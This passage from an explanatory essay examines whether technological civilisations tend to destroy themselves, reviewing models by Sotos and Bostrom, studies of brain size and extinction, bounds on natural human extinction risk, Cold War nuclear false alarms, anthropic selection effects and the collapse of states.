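Sotos's civilisations also never learn from failed attacks, because the first attack in his model always succeeds. In reality, a failed attack that killed thousands would probably lead governments to restrict the technology. An earlier model by Cooper, which Sotos generalised, allowed for partial destruction. Each of 10 billion people had a one-in-ten-million chance per year of releasing an agent that killed about half the population, and extinction took 8,000 years on average. These figures imply about 1,000 attacks in the first year, so the population presumably crashes almost at once. Extinction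 probably then takes so long because the few survivors include very few attackers.

Sotos accounts for defence by counting in *E* only those who could defeat existing defences, so a perfect defence would reduce *E* to zero. He doubts that a perfect defence could last, because defenders might have to counter a million different attacks one after another, each time detecting the agent, developing a remedy, and manufacturing and distributing billions of doses in time. These are good reasons to expect defenders to struggle at first, but weaker reasons to expect *E* to stay at a million for 56,000 years.

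Sotos's treatment of space settlement is the least convincing part of his argument. He expects biotechnology to arrive before interstellar settlement, and he treats each settled planet as a separate civilisation with its own *E* and *P*. But with a half-life of 700 years, 82 per cent of civilisations would survive the 200 years that Hawking allowed for reaching the outer moons. If each settled world then founded another every 500 years on average, and each independently ran the same risk, the whole line would have a 50 per cent chance of never dying out. Sotos concedes that rapid colonisation would require him to rework the model, but he discounts this because the Galaxy does not look full. This is circular, since he offers the model as an explanation of why the Galaxy looks empty.

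The same example would also leave plenty of civilisations to hear. They would last 1,000 years on average, so if one appeared each year, as the Green Bank group guessed, about 1,000 would be communicating at any time.

Sotos briefly extends the argument to machines. Machine intelligences could count among the actors in *E*, and malware could spread through a civilisation of networked machines as a disease spreads through people. He thinks designed software would probably be less diverse than evolved organisms, so a single attack would be more likely to work on all of it. This is a specific way a machine civilisation could destroy itself, though engineers who understood the danger could build their systems to differ.

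### Bostrom's urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey balls bring both benefit and harm, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People have drawn many white and grey balls but so far no black one, and they cannot put a ball back.

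Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". A nuclear bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium, which are so hard to make that only states have managed it. Bostrom asked what would have happened if physicists had found a way to release the same energy with a piece of metal, some glass and an electric current. Anybody could then have destroyed a city, and he argued that among billions of people, some would have. He also argued that humanity avoided this by luck, since nobody knew in advance how hard the bomb would be to make.

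Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, governments cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, no institution can reliably solve global problems of cooperation, and people's motives vary so much that a few would cause destruction even if it badly harmed them too.

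Easy nukes are dangerous because of those few people. Other black balls would cause destruction through competition between people with ordinary motives. A weapon might give whoever struck first such an advantage that even a peaceful government would feel compelled to use it. Or millions of people might each profit from an act that does slight damage, as drivers do when they burn petrol, until the combined damage is ruinous. Suppose each of ten rival states gains an advantage by skipping a safety measure, and each omission adds 0.1 percentage points a year to everyone's risk. If all ten skip it, the risk is 1 per cent a year, enough to destroy about 63 per cent of such civilisations within a century. A single state that kept the measure would fall behind its rivals and remove only a tenth of that risk.

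Bostrom also considered a technology whose danger nobody notices until it is too late, as when a physics experiment goes wrong. Better policing would not help prevent such an accident.

The urn leads to disaster only if it contains a black ball and people keep drawing. If each major invention had the same small chance of being black, the risk would accumulate with each invention as it does with each year under a constant hazard rate. But a white ball, such as a fast, general method of making vaccines, could turn an otherwise black ball grey, so the order of the draws matters. Researchers can also sometimes foresee what a line of work will produce and decide not to pursue it. Bostrom recognised both possibilities, although he doubted that the world could hold back a technology completely while rival groups wanted it.

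He set the threshold for devastation well below extinction, at the death of 15 per cent of the world's population or a halving of world economic output for more than a decade. His earlier paper *Existential Risks* distinguishes between endurable disasters, from which the victims can recover, and terminal ones, which kill or permanently cripple them. The disaster caused by a black ball could be endurable, so the hypothesis could be true even if no civilisation ever destroyed itself completely.

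Bostrom's remedies are effective global government and much stronger preventive policing, which might require watching everyone all the time. Sotos likewise did not know whether anything short of perfect surveillance could bring *P* to zero. Critics object that a state with such powers could become a permanent tyranny, a danger Bostrom acknowledged.

### Populations that change their planets

A civilisation might also ruin itself without weapons or malice. *The Anthropocene Generalized* (Frank, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, 2018) uses equations to model a population and the planet it lives on. The population grows by using a resource, but this use degrades the planet, which can then support fewer inhabitants. The first of the paper's three models has a single resource, the second adds a less damaging one, and the third adds runaway change, in which the planet can keep changing by itself.

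The University of Rochester's *Alien apocalypse* describes four kinds of outcome. In a die-off, the population overshoots and falls to a fraction of its peak before it steadies. In the sustainable runs, the population notices the damage, switches from a resource like oil to one like sunlight, and levels off without a catastrophe. In the third group, it collapses without switching. In the last group, it switches and conditions seem to improve, but it has acted too late and collapses anyway.

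Popular Science's *Could astrobiology research convince us to fight climate change?* explains that the outcome depends largely on how quickly the civilisation switches resources and how sensitive its planet is. The modellers chose the settings for both. Vice reports that die-offs were the most common result in the computer runs, but this does not show how often real civilisations suffer them. Adam Frank, the astrophysicist who led the work, told Scientific American's *Alien Anthropocene* that the group was not claiming that any particular history must happen on any particular planet. He was glad that the equations had steady states, since they might have had none. In other runs, the population steadied only after 90 per cent had died, and he doubted that a complex civilisation could survive such a loss.

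In *Triggering A Climate Change Dominated "Anthropocene"*, Savitch, Frank and colleagues (2021) replaced the simplified planet with a climate model. In their equations, burning fuel raises the birth rate and adds carbon dioxide to the air, and the resulting warmth raises the death rate. The key quantity, γ, compares how fast a full-sized population would heat the planet with how fast the population grows. If γ is well above 1, warming halts growth before the planet is full. Their best fit for the Earth since 1820 gives a γ of 1.94.

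They then modelled the Earth in other orbits and with different starting atmospheres. On a planet that began with about 9 parts per million of carbon dioxide, γ was 181 and the population peaked at about a thousandth of what the planet could have supported. With about 5,500 parts per million, γ was 0.25 and the population reached 89 per cent of the limit, because adding carbon dioxide makes less difference when the atmosphere already contains so much. Under most of the conditions they considered suitable for complex life, warming cut growth short, and the population usually began to fall substantially within a few centuries or even decades.

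This decline is inevitable in the model because nothing removes carbon dioxide, the fuel never runs out and the civilisation never responds. The planet keeps warming for as long as anyone is alive, so the only permanent equilibrium is a population of zero. Savitch and colleagues acknowledge these omissions and leave the civilisation's response to later work, since they wanted to know only how often combustion would cause such a crisis. Their link between energy and births is also doubtful, because birth rates on Earth have generally fallen as countries became richer.

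The model matches the Earth's population and temperature since 1820 very closely, but its makers adjusted it to do so. Even a good match would be weak evidence about the future. *Sustainability, collapse and oscillations in a simple World-Earth model* (2017) describes a similar model of population and climate in which futures with completely different endings could look almost the same for centuries.

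Growing energy use might warm a planet even if the energy is clean. *Searching for Technosignatures* (2019) raises the possibility that this happens on every planet with a technological civilisation, because machines eventually turn the energy they use into heat. Humans use about 20 trillion watts. If this came from nuclear fuel and grew by 1 per cent a year, in about 640 years it would reach a tenth of the sunlight the Earth absorbs, enough to warm the planet by roughly 7°C on a simple estimate. The laws of physics do not require energy use to keep growing, however. Collecting sunlight on the ground would also add much less heat, since the planet absorbs most of that energy anyway. Bertolami (2025), in *On Bayesian inference considerations and other issues concerning Drake's equation of Astrosociobiology*, cites an argument that thermodynamics makes such a civilisation inevitably undermine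 its own habitability, but he thinks development could take a more sustainable path.

A collapsed population may also recover. *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe* describes a simple model in which civilisation can fall back to an earlier stage and climb again, with the same chance of each outcome every time. Suppose that each industrial civilisation has a 10 per cent chance of extinction, a 30 per cent chance of spreading to other stars, and a 60 per cent chance of collapsing and later recovering. Three-quarters of such species eventually reach the stars, although most attempts end in collapse. Fewer would reach them if each attempt made the next one harder, for example by using up the most accessible coal and oil.

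## What the record of species shows about the survival value of intelligence

Biologists can compare real species to see whether the more intelligent ones last longer, whereas models can only describe how a technological species might end. Hawking doubted that intelligence has long-term survival value, and people often attribute a harsher version of this view to the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr. But Mayr mostly argued that intelligence rarely evolves. That is a separate claim, because a trait can be very rare and still protect the few species that have it.

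### Mayr's count and Sagan's reply

In 1995 Mayr and the astronomer Carl Sagan debated in a newsletter, *Bioastronomy News*, whether it was worth listening for alien signals. Mayr, in *Can SETI Succeed?*, thought it was not. He assumed that there are 30 million living species and that a species lasts 100,000 years on average, and estimated that as many as 50 billion have existed. Only one of them founded a civilisation. He admitted that the total was speculative. If there had always been 30 million species, his assumptions would give more than a trillion, so he presumably allowed for fewer in the past.

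Mayr also pointed out that of the 60 to 80 main lineages of animals, only the chordates, which include the vertebrates, led to high intelligence. Among the vertebrates, only the mammals did, and among about 24 orders of mammals, only one did. Eyes, by contrast, evolved independently scores of times.

Mayr could think of two reasons for this. Natural selection may not favour high intelligence at all, since millions of species get along fine without it. Or high intelligence may be extraordinarily difficult to acquire, partly because brains use so much energy. Our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees about 5 million years ago, but the large modern brain is less than 300,000 years old. Mayr cited a suggestion that it could evolve only after our ancestors left the trees completely, because mothers needed free arms to carry helpless babies whose brains were still growing. He seems to have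 leaned towards the second reason, which doesn't count against the value of intelligence once a species has it.

Sagan's replies appear in the 1996 reprint, Mayr and Sagan's *A Debate Between Ernst Mayr and Carl Sagan*. He pointed out that if we count planets instead of species, the only inhabited planet we know has produced a technological species, and it still has about 5 billion years left. If we can generalise from the Earth, other inhabited planets should do the same, and if we can't, Mayr's figure of one in 50 billion is worthless too. This is a good answer to Mayr, but it gives little support to Sagan's own optimism, because any observers would find themselves on a planet that had produced intelligence, however rare such planets were.

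Whether intelligence evolved "only once" also depends on how much intelligence is required to count. *Time in mind*, a 2026 review, describes flexible planning in crows and their relatives, whose ancestors split from ours about 320 million years ago. It also describes memory for particular events in cuttlefish, whose ancestors split from ours more than 550 million years ago.

Sagan and Mayr came closest to discussing survival when Sagan brought up asteroids. He estimated a chance of about one in 2,000 that an impact will destroy civilisation in the next century, and argued that any civilisation that lasts long enough must learn to detect and deflect asteroids or die. Mayr called this totally unrealistic, and asked how natural selection could make the survivors of earlier impacts develop electronics. Mayr was right that natural selection cannot prepare a species for future impacts. But Sagan's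 argument only requires that impacts eventually wipe out the species that cannot stop them, so the oldest civilisations would be ones that can.

Mayr said that civilisations are inevitably short-lived, and listed at least 20 in the past 10,000 years. But humans survived the end of the Sumerian and Mayan civilisations, so his list is weak evidence of how long an intelligent species lasts.

### The "lethal mutation"

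The linguist Noam Chomsky restated Mayr's argument in much darker terms. *The Divine Right of Machines* quotes him as writing that Mayr "basically argued that intelligence is a kind of lethal mutation". The phrase is now associated with Mayr, and Resilience's *Are we too smart for our own good?* (2025) presents it as a conclusion he reached late in life.

Mayr's exchange with Sagan contains neither the phrase nor the idea that intelligence kills the species that has it. Mayr wrote that other organisms manage without high intelligence, a much weaker claim than that it is fatal. When Chomsky attributed the idea to Mayr, he may have had another of Mayr's papers in mind, such as "Does It Pay to Acquire High Intelligence?" (1994).

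The argument Chomsky attributes to Mayr is also weak in itself. It measures biological success by numbers. Bacteria and beetles far outnumber mammals, and humans were rare until a few thousand years ago. But small animals outnumber large ones whether or not they are clever, and a species can be rare for millions of years without dying out.

### Brain size among living mammals

A fairer test compares species that differ in brain size but are otherwise similar. Gonzalez-Voyer, González-Suárez and colleagues (2016) did this for 474 living mammal species in *Larger brain size indirectly increases vulnerability to extinction in mammals*. They scored each species' extinction risk from 0 (least concern) to 4 (critically endangered), using the Red List, the international register of threatened species.

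The researchers used path analysis, which begins with diagrams of which traits might influence which others. Each diagram implies that some traits will be unrelated once others are held constant, and researchers reject it if the data contradict this. They compared 36 complete diagrams and allowed for the similarities that related species share through common descent.

In the best-fitting diagrams, a large brain for a given body size was associated with longer pregnancies, later weaning and smaller litters. Longer pregnancies and later weaning were associated with higher extinction risk. A regression on all the traits gave coefficients of 0.49 for pregnancy (95 per cent interval 0.08 to 1.05) and 0.51 for weaning (0.16 to 0.81). The coefficient for brain size was 0.41, but its interval ran from −1.07 to 2.11, so a direct effect could be harmful, helpful or absent. Primates were the only group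 whose best-fitting diagram also included a direct harmful link.

The likely mechanism is slow breeding. A hunted species must replace its losses, and a large-brained mammal cannot easily breed faster. The result held among the 228 species that people hunt or otherwise exploit, but not among 40 threatened mainly by habitat loss, a group too small to support a firm conclusion. The slow breeding comes from pregnancy and nursing, so it gives no reason to expect intelligent machines, which can be copied, to be vulnerable in the same way.

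More recent work on living species has found a similar pattern. *Assessing patterns of extinction risk amongst mammal species in Nigeria* (Asanbe, 2026) analysed 314 species and found that brain mass was the most consistent predictor of whether a species was threatened by farming, hunting, building or climate change. The study counted a species as exposed to a threat if its Red List entry mentioned that threat at any level of severity, so well-studied animals such as primates may appear more exposed simply because they have longer entries.

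### Brain size among the extinct

Researchers who include extinct species find the opposite. *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction* (Dembitzer, Castiglione and colleagues, 2022) compares 291 living mammal species with 50 that died out between about 115,000 and 500 years ago, when the climate changed quickly and human hunters spread across the world. Brains do not fossilise, so the study uses the space inside the skull to measure brain size.

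The survivors' brains were 83 per cent larger than those of extinct species of the same body size. The gap fell to 53 per cent when the researchers allowed for differences between orders of mammals, and to 14 per cent when they allowed for the whole family tree. The first figure is misleading by itself because many of the extinct species were giant sloths, armadillo-like animals and marsupials, which all had small brains and lived in South America or Australia, where the extinctions were worst. Adding brain size to body size improved the prediction of which species died out, but only raised the share of variation explained from 81 to 84 per cent.

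The pattern goes back much further for carnivores. The University of Texas at Austin's *A Big Brain Was a Good Thing for Ancient Carnivores* describes Eric Abelson's study of 224 species that lived between 40 million and 12,000 years ago. Species with larger brains for their bodies were much less likely to die out in any given period, except among the largest tenth, where brain size made little difference. Because most of that time was before humans existed, this is the best evidence that intelligence helped animals survive natural dangers. But Stanford News' *Brain size might put mammals at extinction risk, Stanford research shows* reports that Abelson's earlier study of several hundred living mammal species found that those with larger relative brains were more often endangered.

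Both results can be right, because studies of living species leave out the ones that died out. Imagine 100 small-brained and 100 large-brained species. Hunters reach a new continent and wipe out 60 of the small-brained species and 20 of the large-brained ones. Much later, 4 of the 40 remaining small-brained species are endangered, and 24 of the 80 large-brained ones. A biologist who looks only at living species will find that the large-brained ones are three times as likely to be endangered, at 30 per cent against 10, even though the hunters wiped out three times as many small-brained species.

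Schowanek, Sheil and colleagues (2026), in *Predictors of extinction risk in large tropical forest mammals*, tested this on 210 species that have lived in the past 130,000 years. Over the whole period, small brains raised the risk of extinction. Among the species that still exist somewhere, brain size had no significant effect on which had survived in each region. Other studies of living species report a reversal, but this one did not find it, so leaving out extinct species probably explains only part of that reversal. The dangers have also changed, and a good memory for distant waterholes, which helps in a drought, is little use against guns or the clearing of a whole forest.

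All these studies use brain size as a stand-in for intelligence, and it may be a poor one. *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* cites a comparison of mammals and birds in which absolute brain size predicted self-control, but brain size relative to body size hardly did. Also, none of the animals had technology. The large-brained ones are now in danger mainly from humans, not from their own intelligence.

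### The natural risk of human extinction

The length of time our own species has lasted is a different kind of evidence. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used it to set an upper limit on the risk of extinction from all natural causes together, including any that nobody has thought of. They assumed a constant hazard rate, *μ*, so the chance of surviving *t* years is *e*<sup>−*μt*</sup>.

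Fossils show that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the annual probability of extinction, *μ*, were 1 in 87,000, the chance of surviving that long would be 10 per cent. If it were 1 in 14,000, the chance would be less than one in a million. Higher rates are even less plausible, and if the species is older than 200,000 years, the upper limits on *μ* are lower.

| Starting point | Years survived | Limit if we accept a 10% chance of such luck | Limit if we accept a one-in-a-million chance |
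|---|---|---|---|
| Modern humans, Ethiopian fossils | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 a year | 1 in 14,000 a year |
| Modern humans, Moroccan fossils | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 a year | 1 in 23,000 a year |
| The genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 a year | 1 in 140,000 a year |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be far lower. Because only survivors can do the calculation, it could underestimate the risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues answer that if the hazard had been very high, the few lucky species to develop science would mostly have done so early, and would have a short history. When they modelled science as arriving by a single chance step, correcting for this bias never doubled the limits. The bias becomes serious only if science could hardly ever appear before a species was nearly 200,000 years old. They doubt this, because signs of modern behaviour appeared in parts of Africa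 more than 100,000 years before they became widespread in Europe.

Fossil estimates of mammal extinction rates include 0.4 and 1.8 extinctions per million species per year, which correspond to average species lifetimes of about 2.5 million and 560,000 years. The median lifetime for species of hominins, the human branch of the family tree, is about 970,000 years after correction for gaps in the fossil record. The brainiest mammals have therefore not lasted unusually long. But there have been few hominin species, and our own ancestors probably drove some of the others to extinction.

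The limits do not cover dangers that earlier humans never faced, such as nuclear war or engineered viruses. They do show that technology can make us only slightly safer in the near future by protecting us from nature. At a risk of 1 in 87,000 a year, natural causes have about a 1 per cent chance of ending humanity in the next 1,000 years, so anyone who expects us to disappear by then must expect humans to cause it. And if the natural risk is below 1 in 870,000 a year, any technology that adds more risk than that makes us less safe overall, even if it removes every natural danger.

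Over tens of millions of years, the balance between the risks and benefits of intelligence changes, because natural causes eventually drive nearly every species extinct. A species that could deflect asteroids or settle other worlds might last far longer than any other animal. Intelligence could therefore cause most species that develop technology to die out sooner, while allowing a few to survive much longer.

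### Why bacteria are the wrong comparison

Hawking was almost certainly right that bacteria would survive a disaster that killed us. But they would also outlast mice, oak trees and beetles, so their survival would not show that intelligence had made us vulnerable. Bacteria are tiny and extremely numerous, and some live deep underground. They are also a vast group of organisms with billions of years of history, while *Homo sapiens* is one species. Testing whether intelligence shortens a lineage's life would require comparing lineages that differ in intelligence and little else. The studies of brain size come closest to this, and over the longest periods they link larger brains to better survival.

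Humans also have advantages that most large animals lack. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, notes that to cause human extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across a wide range of environments and overcome our ability to understand the threat and respond.

### What one technological species can show

Our existence proves that evolution can produce a species with advanced technology, and that such a species can live with nuclear weapons for 81 years. We can infer little from the second fact. If we again reject any level of risk that would have given us less than a 10 per cent chance of surviving this long, the method of Snyder-Beattie and colleagues rules out only an average man-made risk above about 2.8 per cent a year.

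Our survival so far is weak evidence about our long-term prospects. If the risk of destruction is 0.1 per cent a year, a civilisation has a 92 per cent chance of surviving the first 81 years. If the risk is 0.001 per cent, the chance is 99.9 per cent. Yet over 10,000 years, practically every civilisation would be destroyed at the higher risk, and only about one in ten at the lower.

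## What human history shows about technological self-destruction

In the 81 years that people have lived with nuclear weapons, officers and officials have several times believed that a nuclear attack had begun. These near misses are the closest thing we have to a historical test of the self-destruction claim, but historians still dispute how close some of them came to causing a war.

### The submarine off Cuba

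In October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, four Soviet submarines sailed for Cuba, each carrying one nuclear torpedo. On 27 October American warships found one of them, B-59, and dropped practice depth charges to make it surface. The crew had lost contact with Moscow, the heat on board was extreme, and they could hardly tell practice charges from real ones.

The best-known account of what followed comes from Vadim Orlov, who ran the submarine's radio interception. Orlov recalled in Mozgovoi's *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (2002) that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, shouted "We're going to blast them now!" Savitsky then controlled his temper, consulted the political officer and Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, and decided to surface.

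Other accounts put the worst moment after the submarine had surfaced. According to the National Security Archive (2022), an American research institute that publishes declassified documents, a plane flew low over the conning tower, shining searchlights and firing its guns. Savitsky thought war had started and ordered the crew to dive urgently and prepare the nuclear torpedo. But a signals officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling rather than attacking, and called Savitsky back.

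In this version the order never reached the torpedo crew. The pacifist paper Peace News summarises a different version, which the historian Serhii Plokhy drew from the memories of two other officers. They recalled that Savitsky gave the order to prepare the torpedo twice, first while the submarine was still submerged and again after the plane had passed and he had got down to the control room.

The evidence for all this is thin. The National Security Archive notes that none of these witnesses saw the exchange on the tower. Arkhipov did, but he left out his own part in his only public account, in 1997. He said only that a blinded captain might have dived by instinct and then believed he was at war. The historian Sergey Radchenko points out that the story of Arkhipov's role depends on oral testimony, and that the documents Russia's defence ministry released in 2022 do not mention the incident.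 Several officers remember an order to prepare the torpedo, so Savitsky probably gave one. The popular story that Arkhipov alone vetoed a launch is less well supported. A launch would not necessarily have started a world war, but American leaders would have had to decide within hours how to respond to a nuclear attack on their fleet.

### False alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the president was supposed to direct a nuclear war, although he was not on board. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, commanders stood down after six minutes, when satellites had not confirmed any launch.

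Software that simulated an attack, which NORAD was using to test its computers, had somehow crossed into the live display. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls it a distortion to blame a technician who loaded a training tape by mistake, as many accounts do. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the fault. This is more worrying than a misplaced tape, because engineers could not be sure that they had repaired it.

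The phone call in the title was to Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser. Robert Gates, who worked for the National Security Council and later became Secretary of Defense, wrote that Brzezinski's military assistant woke him to report 250 missiles, then called again to report 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the president when he learned in a third call that other warning systems had detected nothing. Kimball (2019) dates the call to 3 June 1980, so the date is uncertain.

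There was certainly a false alarm on that date. NORAD's computers sent routine messages that normally showed 000 missiles, and a faulty 46-cent chip turned some of the zeros into twos. Bomber crews started their engines before officers established that the satellites and radars had detected nothing. There was another false alarm of the same kind three days later.

Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, told Carter to expect more false alarms, but said that the people who read the data would prevent any irreversible step. The political scientist Scott Sagan was less confident. He argued that the same alarm could have ended worse during a Soviet missile test or a political crisis, and that officials who blamed a cheap chip were avoiding the faults of the whole system. Sagan's argument seems stronger, because exposing these errors required independent sensors, which could also have detected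 a real missile test.

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported one American missile, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at a bunker near Moscow, had a hunch that the warning was false and stuck with it, according to Physics Today. Roggeveen attributes the alarm to a rare alignment of the satellites with sunlight on high clouds.

Petrov deserves credit, but he probably did not prevent a nuclear war on his own. The computer sent its alarm up the chain of command automatically, and three higher headquarters would have assessed it before the country's leaders decided anything. Soviet forces were also organised to retaliate after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, rather than on a warning alone. But nobody knows what would have happened if he had confirmed the attack, and he could not have known at the time.

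Historians disagree even more about Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise that November in which staff practised releasing nuclear weapons. According to American intelligence records described by Jones and Hoffman in *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets*, Soviet aircraft in East Germany were on 24-hour alert, loaded with nuclear bombs. Miles used archives from former Warsaw Pact countries to argue in *The War Scare That Wasn’t* that Soviet leaders never mistook the exercise for a disguised attack and never considered striking first. He also thinks the Soviet project for detecting a surprise attack, often described as the source of the panic, was barely beyond research and development. Both accounts could be true, because commanders can put aircraft on alert as a precaution while their leaders expect no war.

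Miles adds that there are so few cases of this kind that reinterpreting one changes the overall conclusion. Our survival is also only weak evidence that the risk was low, as a rough calculation shows. If there have been ten incidents as serious as these, and each had a one in ten chance of leading to nuclear war, the chance of getting through all ten was 35 per cent. If each had a one in a hundred chance, it was 90 per cent, which is only about 2.6 times as high.

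### A nuclear war is not the same as extinction

Even a full nuclear war would probably not kill everyone. Famine might cause most of the deaths. Burning cities would produce soot. If the heat of the fires lifted the soot into the stratosphere, where rain could not wash it out, it could block sunlight for years and ruin harvests. Scientists named this possibility "nuclear winter" in the 1980s.

*Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a National Academies review of the evidence commissioned by Congress, examines scenarios ranging from a single explosion to large exchanges. It finds major uncertainties at every stage: how much would burn, how high the smoke would rise, how the climate would respond, and what would happen to ecosystems and societies. It does not assess radioactive fallout. Speakers at the launch wanted researchers to pay less attention to extreme cases and more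 to the range of possible outcomes, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*.

Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, describes scientists as divided. Xia and colleagues made one of the gravest estimates in 2022, calculating that a war between the United States and Russia could starve more than five billion people. In 2018, Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos modelled a smaller war, between India and Pakistan. They found that much less soot would reach the stratosphere than earlier studies had assumed, and expected no nuclear winter.

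Even if Xia and colleagues are right, more than a billion people would survive, and Australia and New Zealand could still grow a good deal of food. If only one person in a thousand survived, about eight million people would remain, roughly as many as lived on Earth before farming. These survivors might never rebuild an industrial society. If they didn't, nuclear war would still end the period in which our civilization is detectable, which *L* measures. But for humans to go extinct, something else would also have to kill the people in every refuge, such as a disease or a collapse of food supplies much longer than the models predict.

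### Disasters that leave nobody to record them

No human record could contain a disaster that killed everyone. In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argue that this selection effect makes the past look safer than it was. If a disaster has a chance *P* of happening, and observers exist afterwards with probability *Q*, then the share of surviving worlds with that disaster in their past is

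$$\frac{PQ}{1-P+PQ}$$

Suppose 1,000 worlds each have a 50 per cent chance of a terrible war, and such a war kills everyone nine times out of ten. War breaks out on 500 worlds and leaves survivors on 50 of them. The other 500 worlds have no war. That leaves 550 worlds with historians, and only 50 of those worlds, or 9 per cent, have such a war in their past. Historians who took that figure as the risk would underestimate it more than fivefold.

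In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas disputes this conclusion. He accepts that we could never discover such a disaster in our past, but denies that this biases our estimates in the way survivorship bias does. The disagreement depends on whether our own survival counts as evidence. Suppose there are also 1,000 safer worlds, where the chance of war is only 5 per cent. No war occurs on 950 of the safer worlds, compared with 500 of the dangerous ones. If your world has no war in its past, and you at first thought it equally likely to belong to either group, the odds that it is one of the safer worlds are now 950 to 500, or 1.9 to one. A calculation that ignores selection effects gives the same odds.

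The peaceful record loses nearly all its value as evidence only if you take your own survival as given. You then compare the 99.5 per cent of survivors in the safer group who see no war with the 91 per cent in the dangerous group, which gives odds of only 1.09 to one in favour of the safer group. But this comparison ignores the fact that fewer of the dangerous worlds have survivors. That seems a good objection, although it leads into a wider dispute about what we can infer from our own existence.

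Whoever is right, the selection effect is small for nuclear war, because such a war would leave survivors. If 500 of 1,000 worlds had a nuclear war, and one in a hundred of those wars killed everyone, 995 worlds would have survivors. Of these, 495 would have had a war, or 49.7%, almost exactly the true rate of 50%. The absence of a nuclear exchange since 1945 is therefore evidence, though weak, that the danger has not been extremely high. The selection effect matters far more for an engineered disease or a hostile AI that would leave nobody alive.

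### The fall of states

Many past civilisations collapsed and left witnesses, and some writers have used these cases to estimate how long technological civilisations last. In 2002 the science writer Michael Shermer averaged the lifetimes of 60 historical civilisations, got about 420 years, and used this figure as *L* in the Drake equation.

Researchers have tested more carefully whether states become more fragile as they age. *The Life-Spans of Empires* (Samuel Arbesman, 2011) found that the lifetimes of 41 empires, which averaged about 220 years, fitted a constant hazard rate, so an old empire was no more likely to fall in a given year than a young one. *The Vulnerability of Aging States* (Scheffer and colleagues, 2023) used two larger datasets: Seshat, a databank of historical societies, and MOROS ("Mortality of States"), a list of 324 states from between about 2000 BC and AD 1800. It found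 instead that a state's risk of ending rose steeply over roughly its first two centuries and then levelled off.

Scheffer and colleagues suggest that states may weaken through environmental damage, growing complexity, inequality, or institutions that let elites extract wealth from everyone else. The survival curves cannot show which of these is responsible. The data also depend on what historians count as one state and when they say it ended. Conquest or regime change can end a state while most of its people keep farming as before, and small states that lasted only a few years are more likely to be missing from the records.

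Luke Kemp, one of Scheffer's co-authors, covers more than 400 societies over 5,000 years in *Goliath's Curse* (2025). His "Goliaths" are societies where a few people dominate the rest by controlling the best weapons and food that can be stored and seized, such as grain, and where leaving is hard. He argues that inequality makes these societies fragile, and that their collapse often helped ordinary people by freeing them from taxes and forced labour. Skeletons from after the fall of Rome, for example, are taller. That may be partly because a smaller population had more land per person, which is less reassuring if the population shrank because many people died.

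Humanity has outlived all 324 states in MOROS and the civilisations on Mayr's list. A civilisation's technology can also survive the end of a state. The Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, but its successors went on broadcasting and launching spacecraft, so a distant astronomer would have noticed no break. Shermer's 420 years therefore measure something different from *L*.

Kemp expects the next collapse to be much worse than earlier ones, because states now have nuclear weapons, most people can no longer produce their own food, and one economy connects nearly every country. That connection makes the past less reassuring. If ten isolated regions each have a 10 per cent chance of collapsing in a century, the chance that all ten collapse is one in ten billion. If they are so closely tied that one cannot collapse without the rest, the chance is 10 per cent. The historical record comes mostly from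 a world of separate regions, so it cannot show that a worldwide collapse is unlikely, or that one would cause human extinction.

### Restraint

People have also given up dangerous weapons. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and about 12,200 at the start of 2025, a fall of more than 80 per cent. Much of the fall came from treaties between Washington and Moscow that let each side inspect the other.

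Progress in reducing nuclear arsenals has since stalled. The total number of warheads has recently fallen because retired ones are being dismantled, but the number available for use has begun to rise. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. The remaining warheads could still destroy every large city, so the cuts have done more to limit the scale of a war than to prevent one.

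Arms control of this kind would probably fail for a technology that is cheap, profitable and easily copied. Only states have managed to make nuclear warheads, and nobody sells them for profit. Two governments owned nearly all of them, and inspectors could count the missiles and bombers. If nuclear bombs had been easy to make, as in Bostrom's "easy nukes" example, an agreement between two governments could not have limited them.

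The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a better test because it restricted cheap, profitable products. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone layer, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. Governments have since phased out about 99 per cent of the chemicals the treaty covers. Scientists expect the ozone layer to recover over most of the world by about 2040 and over Antarctica by about 2066.

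Several things made it easier to phase out CFCs. Few companies made them, and the largest could profit from substitutes. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that didn't join, and a fund helped poorer countries pay for the change. Cheating could also be detected by measuring gases in the air. When emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, rose after 2012, researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the discovery.

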